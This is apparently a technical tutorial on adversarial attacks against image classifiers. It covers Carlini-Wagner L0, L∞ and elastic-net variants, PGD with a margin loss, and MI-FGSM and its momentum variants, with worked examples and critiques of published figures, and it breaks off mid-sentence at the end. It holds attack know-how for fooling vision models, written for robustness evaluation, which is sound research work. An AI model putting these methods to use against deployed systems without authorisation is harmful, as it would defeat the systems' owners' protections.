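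The paper doesn't explain one discrepancy in its distances. For MNIST with a random target, the comparison of loss functions lists a mean distance of 3.47 for f6, but the final results list 1.76 for an attack using the same loss. The first table may contain squared distances, which the released code tracks while it runs. The square roots of its three f6 figures, for the easiest, random and hardest classes, are 1.39, 1.86 and 2.46, close to the 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 in the final results. The match isn't exact, and the two tables may not use the same images. Anyone comparing a new model with these figures should use the final results and calculate ‖δ‖₂ directly from the saved images.

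## Running the Carlini-Wagner attack for other distances, and its loss inside other attacks

Carlini and Wagner published L0 and L∞ versions alongside their L2 attack. These distances are harder to minimize with gradient descent because the L0 distance jumps by 1 as soon as a pixel changes, and the L∞ distance depends only on the largest change. Both versions therefore solve a series of easier problems, each starting from the previous solution.

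### Changing as few pixels as possible

The L0 attack lets every pixel change at first, then rules pixels out:

1. Run the L2 attack, changing only the pixels that are still free.
2. Compute the gradient g of the margin loss at the adversarial example, and give each free pixel i the score |gᵢδᵢ|.
3. Freeze the pixel with the lowest score at its original value.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, then return the last adversarial example.

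The score estimates how much a pixel's change helped to lower the loss. When Carlini and Wagner ignored the gradient and froze the pixel with the smallest change, the final L0 distance was 1.5 times as large. Their printed rule freezes the pixel with the smallest gᵢδᵢ, without absolute values. A helpful change makes that product negative, so the rule would freeze the most useful pixel first. Villalba (2020), in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_l0*, multiplies the absolute values of gᵢ and δᵢ instead.

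Suppose the target class is 3.8 logits behind, and brightening four black pixels closes the gap by 4, 2, 0.5 and 0.1 logits per unit of brightness. The L2 attack raises the pixels by about 0.75, 0.38, 0.09 and 0.02, which gives scores of 3.0, 0.75, 0.05 and 0.002. The L0 attack freezes the fourth pixel, then the third, then the second, leaving the first to close the gap alone by rising 0.95. This increases the L2 distance from 0.84 to 0.95. If the first pixel had started at 0.1, it could have risen by only 0.9, and the attack would have stopped at two pixels.

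The attack never unfreezes a pixel, so it can miss a smaller set of pixels that would also work. It starts the constant c at 10⁻⁴, doubles it after each failure and gives up above 10¹⁰. Starting each round from the previous solution makes the attack about as fast as a single L2 run on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It is much slower on ImageNet, where an Inception v3 image has 89,401 pixels.

Villalba's version, which also handles speech, freezes up to about half of the changed values in one round. According to a comment in the code, Carlini's stricter cut-offs removed one audio sample at a time, which was too slow. Freezing many values at once is faster but more likely to freeze one that the attack needed, so the two versions may return different L0 distances for the same model.

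The earlier L0 attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) of Papernot and colleagues, instead starts with no changed pixels and repeatedly adds the pair of pixels that best raises the target class's score while lowering the others. It sets each chosen pixel to black or white and can't undo an early choice that later turns out to be unnecessary.

On MNIST with a random target class, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 16 pixels on average. JSMA changed 45 when it used probabilities and 56 when it used logits. On CIFAR-10 the averages were 13, 110 and 58, in the same order. All three attacks succeeded on every image in these tests. JSMA couldn't run on ImageNet, because checking every pair of values would take about 2³⁶ operations per step. There, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed to change 48 pixels when any wrong class would do, 410 for a random class and 5,200 for the least likely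 one.

A change with a small L0 distance can still be easy to see, because the L0 attack doesn't limit how much each pixel changes. Its changes to MNIST digits are noticeable. For colour images, an evaluator should also state what counts as one change. JSMA counts each colour channel separately. Carlini and Wagner normally count a pixel once even if all three channels change, but they relaxed this rule when comparing their attack with JSMA.

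### Limiting the largest change

For L∞, Carlini and Wagner first tried minimising the distance directly:

minimise c·f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞

This worked poorly because the distance term pushes down only the largest change. Suppose δ₁ = 0.500 and δ₂ = 0.499, and both changes help the attack. The loss term pushes each of them up with strength 0.4, while the distance term pushes the larger one down with strength 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the larger falls by 0.006 at each step and the other rises by 0.004:

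(0.500, 0.499) → (0.494, 0.503) → (0.498, 0.497) → (0.492, 0.501)

The two values keep trading places. After two steps, each has fallen by only 0.002.

Carlini and Wagner replaced the distance with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c·f(x + δ) + Σᵢ (|δᵢ| − τ)⁺

If τ is 0.45 in the same example, the penalty reduces both changes together, each by 0.012 in two steps. The attack starts with τ = 1. Whenever it finds an adversarial example with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from there. It stops when it can't keep every change below τ. It chooses c by the same doubling procedure as the L0 attack.

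The paper omits the absolute value from the penalty, so darkening pixels would not be penalized. *attack_cw.py*, which is based on the Foolbox attack library, includes the absolute value, as does Villalba's (2020) *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_linf*. Both programs save rounds by lowering τ to the largest change they found before multiplying it by 0.9.

Both also stop once τ reaches 1/256, about one grey level, so they don't search for smaller distances. This limit matters for fragile models, since Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack on Inception v3 had an average distance of 0.004, almost exactly 1/256. In *attack_cw.py*, a round counts as successful if the label changes, even if some pixel values have moved by more than τ. An evaluator should therefore measure the distance on the returned image rather than rely on the final τ.

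### Were the new attacks "never worse"?

In their abstract, Carlini and Wagner describe their attacks as "often much more effective (and never worse)" than earlier ones, but their L∞ results contradict this in one case. The table gives mean L∞ distances, on the 0–1 scale, for their attack and for iterative gradient sign, which is I-FGSM with a search for the smallest successful ε.

| Attack and target | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
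|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, easiest class or untargeted | 0.13 | 0.0092 | 0.004 |
| Iterative gradient sign, easiest class or untargeted | 0.14 | 0.0078 | 0.004 |
| Carlini-Wagner, random class | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| Iterative gradient sign, random class | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| Carlini-Wagner, hardest class (least likely on ImageNet) | 0.23 | 0.019 | 0.01 |
| Iterative gradient sign, hardest class (least likely on ImageNet) | 0.26 | 0.023 | 0.03 |

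For the easiest class on CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack's distance is 18% larger than iterative gradient sign's. Both attacks succeeded on every image, so the difference can't come from failed images being left out of the average. The two attacks tie in the untargeted ImageNet test, and the Carlini-Wagner attack finds smaller distances in the other tests. Its advantage is under 20% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but larger for targeted attacks on ImageNet, where iterative gradient sign also failed on 1% to 2% of images.

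The body of the paper calls the L∞ attack "comparable in quality to prior work", which fits these numbers better than the abstract does. The attack was also about ten times slower than iterative gradient sign.

Carlini and Wagner also write that they can give an ImageNet image any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which is a stronger claim than their averages support. Flipping that bit changes a value by one grey level, or 0.0039. This matches the average of 0.004 for untargeted attacks, but the average for a random target class was 0.006, about one and a half grey levels.

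### Adding an L1 term: the elastic-net attack

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, extended the L2 attack to take account of L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all values. Their elastic-net attack solves

minimise c·f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², with every value of x + δ in [0, 1]

With β = 0, this is the Carlini-Wagner L2 problem. The squared penalty on a tiny change is close to zero, so the L2 attack tends to leave many tiny changes in place. The L1 penalty grows at the same rate for small and large changes, so adding it tends to remove those that contribute little.

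The tanh change of variables doesn't work well here. When Chen and colleagues used it with Adam and raised β from 0 to 0.01, the mean L1 distance on MNIST fell only from 22.46 to 22.27. They instead take a gradient step on the pixel values and then shrink the perturbation. Changes of size β or less become zero, and larger ones move towards zero by β. With β = 0.001, changes of 0.0004, −0.030 and 0.200 become 0, −0.029 and 0.199. With this method, the same increase in β cut the mean L1 distance from 22.63 to 13.56.

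The standard version of this method shrinks each change by β times the learning rate, while Chen and colleagues shrink it by β itself. At their initial learning rate of 0.01, this gives the L1 term 100 times the weight it has in the formula. An evaluator can't expect the same results from using their β in a program that follows the standard version.

The attack keeps either the successful example with the smallest combined L1 and L2 penalty (the EN rule) or the one with the smallest L1 distance (the L1 rule). With β = 0.001 and random target classes, Chen and colleagues obtained these mean distances, with every attack succeeding on every image:

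| Attack | MNIST L1 | MNIST L2 | ImageNet L1 | ImageNet L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 22.46 | 1.97 | 232.2 | 0.71 |
| Elastic-net, EN rule | 17.4 | 2.00 | 69.5 | 1.56 |
| Elastic-net, L1 rule | 14.11 | 2.21 | 40.9 | 1.60 |

Estimating L1 robustness from the L2 attack's perturbations would overestimate the distance by a factor of 1.6 on MNIST and 5.7 on ImageNet. The elastic-net examples also transferred better from an ordinary MNIST network to a defensively distilled one, with a best success rate of nearly 99%, compared with nearly 88% for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Foolbox includes both the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and the elastic-net attack with the EN rule.

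### When "CW" means PGD

In many papers on adversarial training, "CW" refers to PGD with the margin loss. For an untargeted L∞ attack, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓ[max_{i≠y} Z(xₜ)ᵢ − Z(xₜ)_y]))

This attack has a fixed budget and no distance term, search for c, or tanh variable. Like the original, it has the useful property that multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the sign of the gradient.

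Mądry and colleagues used the name this way in 2017, when they minimised Carlini and Wagner's loss with PGD. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) defines the "CW∞" in its experiments as the L∞ version of the CW loss, optimised with 100 steps of PGD. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still lists the Carlini-Wagner loss among the losses that PGD typically maximises.

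*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) tested PGD with both losses on a model trained with Mądry and colleagues' method and on one trained with its own method, which also alters the labels. The table shows robust accuracies, with the number of PGD steps in brackets. The budget is 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Source | Model | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
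| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST, adversarially trained | 93.2% (40) | 94.0% (40) |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 45.8% (20) | 46.8% (30) |
| Wang and Zhang | CIFAR-10, Mądry's method | 47.2% (100) | 48.1% (100) |
| Wang and Zhang | CIFAR-10, their method | 63.7% (100) | 60.7% (100) |
| *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 55.79% (100) | 54.19% (100) |
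| *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* | CIFAR-10, MART (a variant of adversarial training) | 57.88% (100) | 54.58% (100) |

The margin loss was slightly weaker than cross-entropy in the first three rows and stronger in the others, by about three percentage points on two models. An evaluator can run both attacks and count an image as robust only if both fail. Raising κ to 50 made little difference in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST test, where accuracy was 93.9% instead of 94.0%.

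Confusing the two meanings of "CW" can change a result far more than the choice of loss does. Wang and Zhang use both in one paper. Their model had 60.3% accuracy under "CW200", their name for 200 steps of PGD with the margin loss. Under "Ori-CW", the original attack, the same type of model had 65.4% accuracy with one group of settings and 88.2% with another. They don't explain how they calculated accuracy for an attack that has no distance limit. Such an attack should eventually find an error on almost any image, so 88.2% suggests either an unstated limit or a failed run.

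*Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) also lists Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 defence, with an accuracy of 47.0% under PGD but only 8.0% under "CW". Mądry and colleagues themselves reported 46.8% under "CW". The gap could arise if one attack was allowed much larger changes, so the two "CW" figures are comparable only if the algorithm and budget match.

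The settings and the form of the result usually show which attack the researchers ran:

| Detail | Original attack | PGD with the margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | c, search steps, learning rate | ε, step size, number of steps |
| Result | a mean or median distance | robust accuracy at ε |
| Most common distance | L2 | L∞ |
| Typical name | C&W L2 | CW-20, CW∞, PGD-cw |

For example, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) lists binary-search steps and reports a mean L2 distance, so it used the original attack. *CausalAdv* (2021) labels its columns "CW-20" and "CW-40" beside "PGD-20" and "PGD-40", which points to PGD with a different loss. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by calling its attack "PGD-cw". An accuracy figure alone doesn't show which attack was used, because an evaluator can also run the original attack and count the images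 whose distance exceeds a stated budget.

Some researchers run the Carlini-Wagner attack but project the perturbation back into the budget after every step, as in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (2021). The paper warns that this and other changes may have weakened the attack. Its results are an upper bound on robustness, like those of any attack, although the paper calls them a lower bound.

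## Running the momentum iterative attack

The momentum iterative attack, MI-FGSM, replaces the latest gradient in I-FGSM with a running sum of the gradients. Dong and colleagues took the idea from Polyak's 1964 momentum method, which speeds up gradient descent and helps it get past small bumps and narrow valleys in the loss.

### The algorithm

The following procedure attacks one image with pixel values between 0 and 1.

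```
alpha = epsilon / T
g     = 0
x_adv = x

repeat T times:
    grad  = gradient of J(x_adv, y) with respect to x_adv
    g     = mu * g + grad / sum(|grad|)
    x_adv = x_adv + alpha * sign(g)
    x_adv = clip x_adv to [x - epsilon, x + epsilon]
    x_adv = clip x_adv to [0, 1]

return x_adv
```

J is normally the cross-entropy loss for the correct class y. Each iteration computes one gradient and divides it by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. It then multiplies the accumulated gradient g by μ, adds the normalized gradient to get the new g, and moves each input value up or down by α according to the sign of the corresponding entry in the new g. With μ = 0, the procedure is I-FGSM.

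| Setting | Value in Dong and colleagues' main tests |
|---|---|
| Budget ε | 16 on the 0–255 scale |
| Steps T | 10 |
| Step size α | ε/T = 1.6 |
| Decay factor μ | 1.0 |

Their winning untargeted competition entry used the same T and μ. For the targeted contest, they kept μ at 1.0 but took 40 steps for budgets below 8 and 20 for larger ones.

### Staying within the limits

Each step changes a value by at most α, so T steps change it by at most Tα = ε. The result stays within the budget, which is why Dong and colleagues' published algorithm has no projection step. The first clipping line above becomes necessary if Tα exceeds ε, if the attack starts from a random point, or if a variant replaces the sign with something that has no fixed size.

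For example, *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) lists test settings of ε = 16, T = 16 and α = 1.6. Sixteen steps of 1.6 add up to 25.6, which exceeds ε, so the attack depends on the projection in the update formula to stay within the limit. But the paper's algorithm sets α = ε/T, which gives 1.0 for T = 16 and 1.6 for T = 10, so the listed T = 16 may be a misprint for 10.

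Staying within the budget doesn't keep pixel values valid. With ε = 16, a pixel at 250 could rise to 266, which an 8-bit image can't store. The attack therefore needs a second clip, to the range 0 to 255, which the printed algorithm also leaves out. This clip belongs inside the loop, because otherwise later gradients are computed on images the model could never receive.

With α = ε/T, a value can change by the full ε only if all T steps push it the same way. With ten steps and ε = 16, one reversed step leaves the change at 12.8, and three leave it at 6.4. An evaluator with full access to the model can avoid this by taking larger steps and projecting, as PGD usually does. Setting α this way also means that stopping a 20-step run after ten steps gives an attack with half the budget.

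### A worked example

Suppose an image has two values, the budget is 0.03 and the attack takes three steps of 0.01. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses the same three normalised gradients for every version of the attack.

| Step | Normalised gradient | I-FGSM moves | g with μ = 1 | Moves | g with μ = 0.25 | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (+, +) | (0.6, 0.4) | (+, +) | (0.6, 0.4) | (+, +) |
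| 2 | (0.8, −0.2) | (+, −) | (1.4, 0.2) | (+, +) | (0.95, −0.10) | (+, −) |
| 3 | (0.7, 0.3) | (+, +) | (2.1, 0.5) | (+, +) | (0.94, 0.28) | (+, +) |

I-FGSM reverses the second value at step two and ends with the perturbation (0.03, 0.01). With μ = 1, the 0.4 carried over from the first step outweighs the new −0.2, so the second value keeps rising and the perturbation ends at (0.03, 0.03). With μ = 0.25, only 0.1 carries over, so the second value reverses again at step two. The two contributions cancel at μ = 0.5, and the second value reverses only when μ is below that.

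Ignoring the reversal keeps the direction steadier, but the second step raises the loss by less. According to the latest gradient, raising the second value would lower the loss. To a first approximation, I-FGSM lowers that value and gains 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 units of loss, while MI-FGSM raises it and gains only 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

### What the normalisation does

The sign function's output doesn't depend on the overall scale of its input, so dividing a gradient by its norm wouldn't change the step if that gradient were used alone. The division only changes how much weight each iteration's gradient has in the sum. Dong and colleagues added it because they noticed that gradients vary widely in size between iterations. One reason is that the cross-entropy gradient is small while the model is confident and grows as the attack succeeds.

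The three gradients in the example could have come from raw gradients of (0.006, 0.004), (8, −2) and (0.7, 0.3). Without normalisation and with μ = 1, the sums would be (0.006, 0.004), (8.006, −1.996) and (8.706, −1.696). The second input value would fall at steps two and three, because the large second gradient dominates the sum.

Dong and colleagues write that the normalisation could use any distance measure. Dividing by the mean absolute entry instead of the sum multiplies every g by the same number and leaves the steps of MI-FGSM unchanged, though it does change the steps of some variants described below. When attacking several images at once, the evaluator should compute the norm separately for each image, because otherwise one image's weights depend on the gradients of the others.

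Normalisation can make a tiny gradient usable, but not one that is exactly zero. The division is then 0/0, which a computer stores as "not a number", and that value stays in g for the rest of the run. Adding a small constant to the divisor prevents this, but a zero gradient still adds nothing to g. If the first gradient is zero, the image doesn't change at all, and if a later one is zero, the attack continues in the old direction.

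### Euclidean and targeted versions

For an L2 budget, the attack follows the accumulated gradient itself instead of its sign:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α·gₜ₊₁/‖gₜ₊₁‖₂

Every step has length α = ε/T, so T steps can't move the image more than ε. Dong and colleagues call this version MI-FGM and tested it with a budget of 16√n on the 0–255 scale, where n is the number of input values. That is the largest L2 distance possible under their L∞ budget, so the L2 test allows every perturbation that the L∞ test allows, and more. This L2 budget is also about 100 times the average distance that Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack needed on Inception v3, so an evaluator measuring L2 robustness with full access to a model needs a far smaller one.

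A targeted attack lowers the loss for the target class t, so it subtracts the step:

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, t)/‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, t)‖₁,  xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α·sign(gₜ₊₁)

The published formula omits the gradient symbol in the numerator, leaving J(xₜ, t). Someone who copied it literally would add the same positive number to every entry of g. Every sign would then be positive, and the attack would only darken the whole image.

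### Choosing μ

Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and tested the resulting adversarial examples on three other networks. The transfer success rate rose until μ was about 1.0 and then fell. At μ = 1, g is the sum of all the normalised gradients. A μ below 1 gives older gradients less weight than newer ones, and a μ above 1 gives them more. After ten steps, the first gradient has 1/512 of the tenth's weight at μ = 0.5 and 512 times its weight at μ = 2.

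As μ increases further, every step repeats the first one, and T equal steps of ε/T add up to exactly one FGSM step of ε. Raising the decay factor from 0 to very high values therefore turns I-FGSM into FGSM.

The peak near μ = 1.0 was measured on transfer attacks. When Dong and colleagues ran the attacks directly on four source models, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both succeeded on at least 98.5% of images, and their success rates never differed by more than 0.1 percentage points. Based on these figures, an evaluator with full access to the model has no reason to prefer μ = 1, or to use momentum at all.

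### Why momentum might help transfer

To see how momentum changes the path, Dong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations, averaged over 1,000 images. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For two sign steps, it equals 1 minus twice the share of values that changed direction, so a similarity of 0.8 means that 10% reversed. MI-FGSM had the higher similarity throughout. This largely follows from the method's design, because at μ = 1 the newest gradient has only a tenth of the total weight by the tenth step. The measurement confirms that the steps are steadier but doesn't show that steadiness causes transfer.

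Dong and colleagues' main explanation is that momentum helps the attack escape poor local maxima. Models trained on the same task learn similar decision boundaries, but each misclassifies some small regions that the others get right. I-FGSM easily gets trapped in such a region, and the resulting image fools the source model and few others. Momentum steadies the direction of the updates, which can carry the image past the region. They compare crafting an adversarial image to training a network, with the source model as the training data and the target model as the test data. In this comparison, an image that fools only the source model has overfitted.

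MI-FGSM may also fool more models simply because its steadier steps produce a larger perturbation in L2 distance, whatever its direction. In the worked example, both attacks have an L∞ distance of 0.03, but the L2 distance is 0.032 for I-FGSM and 0.042 for MI-FGSM.

Some later measurements fit this explanation. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) ran both attacks on ResNet-34 with ε = 8/255. They measured how visible the changes were with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images. The distance was 11.7 for I-FGSM and 30.3 for MI-FGSM. But size can't explain everything, because in the same comparison PGN had a smaller distance than an attack called RAP (56.4 against 68.0) and still transferred better to every other model.

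A fairer test would give I-FGSM larger steps with projection until its perturbations were as long as MI-FGSM's. If MI-FGSM's examples still transferred better, perturbation length alone couldn't be the reason. Dong and colleagues don't report such a test.

More recent attacks look for flat regions of high loss. If another model's loss surface is a slightly shifted copy of the source model's, the shift may move a narrow peak away from the image, while a wide plateau still covers it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, 2025) warn that a region can look flat by one measure and still have sharp changes nearby. Momentum would fit this explanation if it tends to carry images past narrow peaks, but MI-FGSM doesn't measure flatness.

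### Whether the attack converges

An optimiser converges if running it for long enough brings it as close as desired to a solution. Sign steps make convergence difficult because they don't shrink near a maximum. For example, if a single value starts at 0, with a budget of 1, ten steps of 0.1 and a loss that peaks at 0.25, I-FGSM moves it to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then alternates between 0.2 and 0.3.

MI-FGSM with μ = 1 does worse in this example. With only one value, every normalised gradient is +1 or −1. After three steps the sum is 3, so it takes more than three opposing gradients to reverse the search, which continues to 0.5, comes back and ends at 0.1. Smaller steps would narrow I-FGSM's swings but not these, because at μ = 1 the search overshoots the peak by about as far as it travelled to reach it. With μ below 1, older gradients count for less and the search turns sooner. Images with many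 values follow this pattern less exactly, but a loss curve that swings up and down is still a reason to try a smaller μ.

Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, constructed simple problems in which sign steps without momentum never reach the optimum. One of them, turned into a maximisation problem, is

J(x₁, x₂) = −0.5·|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|

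The maximum is at (0, 0). At (1.1, 0.9), the gradient is (−1.5, 0.5), so a sign step lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by the same amount. Once x₂ is larger than x₁, the gradient is (0.5, −1.5) and the next step does the reverse. The sum x₁ + x₂ therefore stays at 2 for any choice of step sizes, but it is 0 at the maximum. The gradient's negative entry is always three times larger in magnitude than the positive one, so steps along the gradient itself would reduce the sum, but the sign function discards this difference.

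Karimireddy and colleagues state that their counterexamples extend to sign steps with momentum. However, MI-FGSM with μ = 1 doesn't get stuck in this particular example, because accumulating gradients recovers some of the size information that taking the sign discards. The two normalised gradients, (−0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, −0.75), add up to (−0.5, −0.5), so both values fall. Any μ between 1/3 and 3 has the same effect at that step.

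For smooth losses, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods* that the expected L1 norm of the gradient has an upper bound proportional to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of steps. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many steps. The proof requires a step size proportional to T^(−3/4) and gives each new gradient a weight proportional to T^(−1/2). It does not include a budget ε. A small gradient also shows only that the search is near a stationary point, which may be a poor one. At ten steps, T^(−1/4) is still 0.56, so the theorem guarantees little for a typical MI-FGSM run.

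### Overshooting or overfitting

The practical evidence is harder to interpret. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) computed examples on ResNet-50 and tested them on Inception v3. I-FGSM's success rate fell from 37.1% with two steps to 15.5% with 20, and MI-FGSM's success rate also fell in longer runs. They attribute these declines to overshooting and oscillation. Dong and colleagues had earlier found that I-FGSM's examples transferred less well as the number of steps rose from one to ten, while MI-FGSM's transfer rate stayed high. They attributed I-FGSM's decline to overfitting.

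The loss on the source model would help to separate these explanations. It should stop rising or swing up and down if the attack overshoots, and keep rising while transfer falls if the attack overfits. In *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks*, Long, Tao and colleagues (2024) plotted the loss on ResNet-34 and found that I-FGSM levelled off below the value their own attack reached, which supports the idea that sign steps limit the search. But in the 2026 comparison, AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, succeeded on 99.5% of images on the source model and transferred to Inception v3 less often than I-FGSM. Better optimisation on the source model evidently doesn't guarantee better transfer, and both problems may be present.

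### Proposed remedies

Most remedies replace the sign with a scaling that keeps some information about gradient size, and many also shrink the steps as the attack proceeds. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced AI-FGM, which uses a modified Adam. With the paper's settings, the first of ten steps accounts for about 20% of the total step length and the last for about 6%. Individual values no longer move by a fixed amount, so the attack needs projection.

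Long and colleagues explain why existing theory on momentum doesn't settle the question for MI-FGSM. The clipping, the sign and the normalisation interact, and many proofs need a momentum weight that steadily rises or falls, while attackers use a constant one. Their attack, AdaMSI-FGM, has the update

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + αₜ·∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)/√vₜ + bₜ·(xₜ − xₜ₋₁))

Here vₜ is the average of the squared gradients so far, calculated separately for each input value, and a small constant keeps the divisor above zero. The momentum weight bₜ adjusts to the size of the latest gradients. For a concave (dome-shaped) loss, the total shortfall from the best possible loss provably grows no faster than √T, so the average shortfall per step shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

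The proof assumes that αₜ shrinks over time, but the experiments used a constant αₜ. AdaMSI-FGM had a lower success rate than MI-FGSM on all four source models. It transferred better in all 12 tests on adversarially trained models, while on ordinary models it did better in six of 12 tests, tied in one and did worse in five. Replacing the sign had a different effect in *Adapting Step-size* (2023), where an earlier adaptive attack, AdaMI-FGM, beat MI-FGSM in 8 of 16 tests on ordinary models but was consistently worse on adversarially trained ones.

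AdaMI, the attack that Tao, Long and colleagues published in December 2025, stays closer to MI-FGSM. It computes g in the same way but divides it by a running average of its own past sizes:

vₜ₊₁ = β·vₜ + (1 − β)·gₜ₊₁²,  xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + αₜ·gₜ₊₁/√vₜ₊₁)

The operations apply to each input value separately. With β = 0, the division turns g into its sign, so the update direction is the same as in MI-FGSM. The step size αₜ shrinks as 1/√t and doesn't depend on T, so an evaluator can stop the run at any point. AdaMI transferred better than MI-FGSM to all seven other models in the main comparison, by 0.4 to 4.3 percentage points, and took about 14% longer. Its changes were also more visible, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 34.6, compared with 30.3 for MI-FGSM, so part of the gain may come from larger perturbations.

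The convergence proof for AdaMI requires μ to shrink towards zero and applies to the average of the images from all steps, but the attack returns the last image. In the experiments, μ shrank by 0.1% per step, so it had fallen by only about 1% after ten steps.

MDCS-MI, from the 2026 paper by Tao, Dai and colleagues, starts from the fact that sign(g) equals g/|g|. The sign step is thus an ordinary gradient step whose step size, α/|g|, grows as g shrinks, while convergence proofs usually need it to fall. MDCS-MI gives each input value a multiplier d and never lets it rise:

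dₜ = min(1/|gₜ₊₁|, dₜ₋₁),  xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + αₜ·dₜ·gₜ₊₁)

It improved on MI-FGSM's transfer to six ordinary models by 0.2 to 7.8 percentage points. But its step size αₜ was two to four times the usual MI-FGSM step size, ε/T, so the larger steps may account for some of the improvement.

An evaluator should also be careful about implementing MDCS-MI from its printed algorithm, which starts d at 1 and divides each gradient by its L1 norm. For an ImageNet image, the entries of g then average less than 0.0001 in absolute value, so almost none would be large enough to lower d, and the image would barely change. The experiments presumably used a different scaling, such as division by the mean absolute entry.

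The proofs for AdaMI and MDCS-MI both assume that the loss is concave throughout the budget. The two papers justify this on the grounds that the budget is small and a successful attack raises the loss, but a straight or bowl-shaped loss can rise too. For a linear classifier, the cross-entropy is convex, not concave, in the input.

These proofs therefore don't guarantee that a failed attack has found the worst image within the budget. An evaluator with full access can check the label after every step, since each intermediate image also lies within the budget. The original image counts as misclassified under attack if any intermediate image succeeds, even if the search later moves away from it.

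### Nesterov and variance-tuned variants

NI-FGSM, from Lin and colleagues, computes the gradient at xₜ + α·μ·gₜ, a point further along the current direction, instead of at xₜ. It uses Nesterov momentum to correct the accumulated direction before taking the step. In a ten-step run at ε = 16 and Inception v3's resolution, with L1 normalisation as printed, the look-ahead shifts each input value by at most 0.00005 grey levels on average. An implementation probably needs to divide the gradient by its mean absolute entry instead for the look-ahead to matter.

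*Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (Wang and He, 2021) introduces VMI-FGSM, which also uses gradients from around the image. At each step, the attack averages the gradients at 20 random points within 1.5ε of the current image, subtracts the gradient at the image itself, and adds the difference to the next step's gradient before normalising. Each step therefore requires 21 gradients instead of one. If the sampling region shrinks to zero, the attack becomes MI-FGSM.

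## Choosing between the two attacks, with a worked example

The table compares the Carlini-Wagner attack, which measures the distance to the nearest error, with the momentum iterative attack, which looks for an error within a fixed budget.

| | Carlini-Wagner (L2 version) | Momentum iterative (MI-FGSM) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | smallest perturbation that causes an error | highest loss within the budget ε |
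| Loss | margin loss, from the logits | cross-entropy |
| Usual distance | L2 | L∞ |
| Optimiser | Adam | sign of the accumulated gradient |
| Pixel limits | tanh change of variables | clipping |
| Main settings | κ, search for c, iterations, learning rate | ε, T, α, μ |
| Gradient computations per image | up to 90,000 by default | 10 |
| Output | closest adversarial example found | an image within ε, adversarial or not |
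| Score | median distance | robust accuracy at ε |

Much of the difference in computation between the two attacks comes from their constraints. An attack can enforce a limit on the size of δ by projecting the image back after each step. But as *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* points out, no simple projection can enforce a condition on the model's prediction, which is why the Carlini-Wagner attack has to search over c.

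### Both attacks on a two-input classifier

Suppose a classifier has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two classes. The correct class has the logit 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5, and the wrong class always has the logit 0. The correct class therefore leads by the margin

m = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5

At x = (0.5, 0.5), the margin m is 1 and the correct class has a probability of 0.73. The classifier is wrong when m is below 0. The gradient of m is (3, 4) everywhere, and its length is 5.

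With κ = 0, the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c·max(m, 0). The margin m falls fastest in the direction opposite to its gradient, so the best perturbation of length s is −s·(0.6, 0.8), which lowers m by 5s. As in the earlier linear model, the attack stops at half of c times the gradient's length, here s = 2.5c, unless it reaches the decision boundary first. The boundary is at s = 1/5 = 0.20, so c must be at least 0.08 to reach it. At c = 0.04, the attack stops at s = 0.10, where the margin is still 0.5. At any c above 0.08, the best solution is δ = (−0.12, −0.16), which has length 0.20 and puts the image exactly on the boundary. A real run keeps an image very slightly beyond the boundary.

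With its default settings, the released code would try these values of c:

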